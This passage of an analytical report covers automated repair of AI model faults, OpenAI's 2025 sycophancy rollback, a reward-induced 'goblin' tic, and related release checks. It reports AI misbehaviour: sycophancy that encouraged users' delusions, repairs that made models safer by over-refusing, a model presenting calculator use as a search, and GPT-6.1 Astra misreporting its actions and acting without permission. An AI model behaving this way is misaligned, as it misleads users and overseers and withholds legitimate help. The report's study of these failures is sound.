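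A smaller test also makes the study's check easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder. With only 50 questions, a repair that caused a loss of about 26 points would pass the study's check, while a harmless repair would hardly ever pass the non-inferiority test. A developer could therefore get more repairs through the study's check by using fewer questions. Still, a loose check makes sense while agents are trying 150 methods, because the developer can save the larger test for the best one.

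Zhang and colleagues gave A3 a much stricter limit of 1 point. Its sycophancy repair lost 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but each score had an error of about 2.5 points. If that is a standard error, which would fit a test of about 400 questions, the true loss could be as high as 6.3 points. The test would need about 31,000 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that a harmless repair meets the limit. Comparing answers question by question would reduce this to about 6,200 if the repair changed whether the answer was correct on one question in ten.

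### Repairing ten traits at once

Repairing one fault can make another worse. The main experiments didn't check for this, so Chen and colleagues ran two larger searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion weights. For a week, 12 agents tried to improve the models on ten traits at once, including deception, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests. Petri scored each repaired model on 548 conversations. Extra gates rejected repairs that made the model incoherent, more aware of being tested, significantly worse on any of the ten traits, or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

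The gates rejected 73 of 340 repairs to the smaller model and 90 of 227 to the larger one. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 and 84 of these rejections, respectively. The highest-scoring repair to the smaller model scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best one that passed, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without the over-refusal gate, the search would have chosen a model that had become safer partly by being less helpful.

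The winning repair only just passed the over-refusal gate. Its average over-refusal rating was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model. It passed because the lower end of its confidence interval, 1.024, was no higher than the limit. Judging by the two intervals, the increase was about 2.6 standard errors, so a direct comparison would probably have found that the repair increased over-refusal. The increase is small, equivalent to about five of the 548 conversations moving from a rating of 1 to 5. But a search for the highest-scoring repair that passes will tend to select one that does as much damage as the gates allow. It also favours repairs whose damage was underestimated by chance.

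Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly more capable model to repair, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only a small part of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method, and the gates again covered over-refusal, awareness of being tested and harm to any of the ten traits. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

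The comparison makes Sonnet's repair look better than it is. The 65% is the best of many scores on Petri, the audit Sonnet was trying to score well on, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent final test. The released model's 72% didn't come from such a search. Anthropic calls Sonnet's solution about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training has to address far more than ten traits.

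### Can benchmarks replace human judgement?

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing but false evidence that a model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested.

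In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they might discover the error only after a company has released a dangerous model.

Chen and colleagues respond that their task is safer to automate because it uses benchmarks, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a repair works. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, similarly argues that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This seems right for narrow questions, such as whether a method lowers a deception score. But people still choose the benchmarks, set the acceptable loss and decide what the scores mean. The public summary reported no loss of capability, even though the data showed losses on IFEval.

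Bowkis and colleagues also warn that different pieces of evidence can share a hidden weakness. Suppose each of four gates misses 10% of bad repairs. If their errors are independent, one bad repair in 10,000 gets through all four. If 2% of bad repairs exploit a weakness common to all the gates, at least one in 50 gets through, 200 times as many. In Chen and colleagues' system, Claude models propose the repairs, review the code, look for cheating, and conduct and score the Petri audits, so these checks probably share some weaknesses. The benchmarks that use fixed rules instead of an AI judge provide more independent evidence.

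Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they measured capability only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. Agents also have nothing to optimise against when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Faults that appear only after days of autonomous work would take much longer to test than the half-hour repairs in this study.

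Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the review process by having one team hide errors in a body of research and another team try to find them. For automated repairs, researchers could submit methods they know are damaging and count how many pass each gate.

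## Two faults in ChatGPT and how they were handled

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's release checks but was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A second fault, a habit of mentioning goblins, did little harm but took OpenAI months to trace.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one updated model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal,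 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. Each change would have done well in a separate test, because the honest answer would still have scored 0.6 points higher. With all three changes together, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so training makes flattery more common.

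The combined model's scores on OpenAI's standard test sets looked good too, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI then gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. The users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

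That user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI measures thumbs ratings, among other things, in these trials, and it had just added the same ratings to the reward. Training had therefore made the model better at winning the approval that the trial measured.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experts, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Employees also set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial had liked it.

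### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complained of absurd flattery while OpenAI monitored early use |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

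OpenAI issued the new instructions within hours of deciding to act and reported that they removed much of the harm. This gave the company time for the slower repair, which it had to carry out gradually to keep the service stable for the about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

The rollback removed the latest update but not the whole fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said publicly that the "last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT kept encouraging some users' delusions through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital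 and three died. Those cases can't be blamed on one version of the model, but they show why a developer should test the version it restores as carefully as the one it withdraws.

### Why a vague warning can justify a delay

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and added sycophancy tests to the release process.

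The threshold rule supports this policy. Suppose delaying a good update by a week loses 1 unit of value, and holding back a bad one saves 19. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 5%, and it probably is when several experienced testers are uneasy. False alarms would also cause little delay. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, so even if the testers had objected to every one, holding each for a week would have meant five weeks of delay in total.

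The same warning would not have justified retraining the model. If a wrong change did as much harm as a right one did good, retraining would have been worthwhile only if the testers were right more than half the time about both the fault and its remedy. "Slightly off" didn't identify either, so it gave no reason to remove the feedback reward rather than the memory change. Trying to make the model less warm might also have worsened its answers to people in distress.

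Holding a release also leaves time for another test, and the obvious one here was to see how the model responded to users with bad ideas. After the release, someone mockingly asked whether to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". A few dozen questions like that might have shown before launch whether the model was too ready to praise bad ideas.

OpenAI's commitment does not specify how many testers must object or what evidence should end a hold, so somebody still has to decide, often under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

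### Training sycophancy out, and what it cost

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI chose further training because standing instructions, though easy to change, affect a model's answers less. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two measurements agree, which is encouraging unless both came from the same scorer that was used for the training reward.

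Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Later tests suggest that suppressing sycophancy can make a model colder, though the complaints could also simply reflect attachment to the old model. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. They scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge what the user was going through. For example, a model that tells a grieving user the truth but ignores the grief passes on sycophancy but fails on acknowledgement.

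An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy failures in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised acknowledgement failures from 0.9% to 15.5%. The benchmark has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for acknowledgement, so the instruction removed about 95 failures and added about 16. A developer can't just subtract one number from the other, because the scenarios were built to provoke failures and their proportions don't match ordinary use. If the two kinds of failure were equally bad, the instruction would do more harm than good once conversations that call for acknowledgement were more than about 1.7 times as common as those that invite sycophancy.

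Milder sycophancy has persisted. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,510 people told a chatbot which way they were leaning on a decision, such as how much tedious work to take on for pay. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbots raised supported the user's leaning. A comparison of models by release date, which included GPT-5.6, showed no significant trend since 2024. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, since a model can stop praising people and still give them mostly arguments for the choice they already favor.

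The chats still narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, but a version set up to be more sycophantic had almost none of this effect. Sycophancy has also been hard to repair automatically, and Chen and colleagues' agents made less progress on it than on any other fault.

### Tracing the goblins

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also give users more control by letting them choose from several default personalities. One of those it later offered, "Nerdy", led to the second fault.

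OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained that the model was overfamiliar after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, and OpenAI didn't pursue them until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

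This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality, whose instructions called for playful language, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of the traffic. The instructions alone could have explained some of the difference, so OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

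This points strongly to the reward, but it doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again would distinguish between the two explanations.

OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy replies, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies with and without the Nerdy instructions. Such a habit can spread when developers reuse the model's own answers as training examples. If a rewarded answer containing the word "goblin" goes into the next set of fine-tuning data, the model can learn to use the word in other settings. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

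### Searching for "frog" and deleting it

The search through that data also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Including "frog" in the search added little work. Suppose 1,000 training examples contain the word and 900 of them really are about frogs. Somebody reads 50, sees that most are fine, and moves on. But a filter that deleted every example containing "frog" would remove the 900 good ones along with the 100 bad ones, a precision of 10%. To avoid that, the filter needs another condition, such as deleting an example only if the user hadn't asked about frogs.

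Even the crude filter might have done little damage here, because a model learns most of what it knows about frogs before fine-tuning. The same mistake is more serious with a word such as "overdose", because the legitimate examples teach the model how to respond to an emergency.

OpenAI's instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex included a condition of this kind. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. The instruction bans talk of goblins, the other listed creatures and animals in general, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Someone who asks Codex for a game about frogs should therefore still get one, even though the ban covers frogs.

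### Which repairs reach furthest and which are easiest to undo

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because it had started training before the company found the cause. The instruction in Codex was a stopgap. The table ranks the repairs to both faults from easiest to hardest to undo.

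| Repair | What it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Creature instruction in Codex | GPT-5.5 in one product | Delete a line, which users can do themselves |
| New instructions for GPT-4o | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI restores the old text |
| Retiring "Nerdy" | The 2.5% of replies that used it | OpenAI offers it again |
| GPT-4o rollback | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI releases the newer weights again, in about a day |
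| Removing the Nerdy reward | Models trained afterwards | Train again with the reward |
| Filtering creature words | Models trained on the filtered data | Train again on the original data |
| Rewarding low sycophancy | Every user of GPT-5 | Train again without that reward |

Changes to training are the hardest to undo, but a repair that affects many people can still be easy to reverse. The instructions for GPT-4o reached as many people as the rollback, and OpenAI could have withdrawn them at once. Instructions still need testing for side effects like the ones in *FIGS*.

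The easier repairs left much of the goblin habit in place. Retiring Nerdy could remove at most the two thirds of mentions that came from that personality. Use of the words fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option. The instruction in Codex had no effect for people who ran GPT-5.5 elsewhere. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee's GPT-5.5 agents, running in a different program called OpenClaw, had used "goblin" in several messages in one day.

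Only the changes to the reward and the data address the cause, and GPT-5.5 couldn't be used to test them because its training had begun too early to include them. Ignoring a harmless word was reasonable in November, but in the four months between the first count and the diagnosis, examples of it accumulated in the data for the next model.

### Later changes to the release checks

OpenAI has since added checks for more kinds of behaviour. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and published new safety tests.

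In 2026, OpenAI described a broader check in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for known and new faults. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its estimates of how common a fault would be after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method would have caught one new fault before launch, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

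Mentions of goblins were rising in the same period, but the search for new faults covered only misalignment, which doesn't include the use of a harmless word. A simple count of words in the old and new replies might have exposed the rise. Mentions increased by 175%, to 2.75 times the earlier level, which is well outside the typical error, provided the word was common enough to measure. The method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

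It should also suit sycophancy like GPT-4o's, which was obvious in single replies. It is less suited to a model that gives in gradually, because the new model writes only the last reply and the old model wrote everything before it.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done and sometimes pressed on with a task without asking permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) takes this account from a Wall Street Journal report. The model had also become less prone to laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and having it persist when a task gets difficult, so the improvement and the regression may be connected.

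In May 2025 OpenAI had said that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, so the cancellation was a change in practice. It was an easier decision than the one over GPT-4o because OpenAI had measurements to act on. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each fault. With GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to trust its testers over its measurements.
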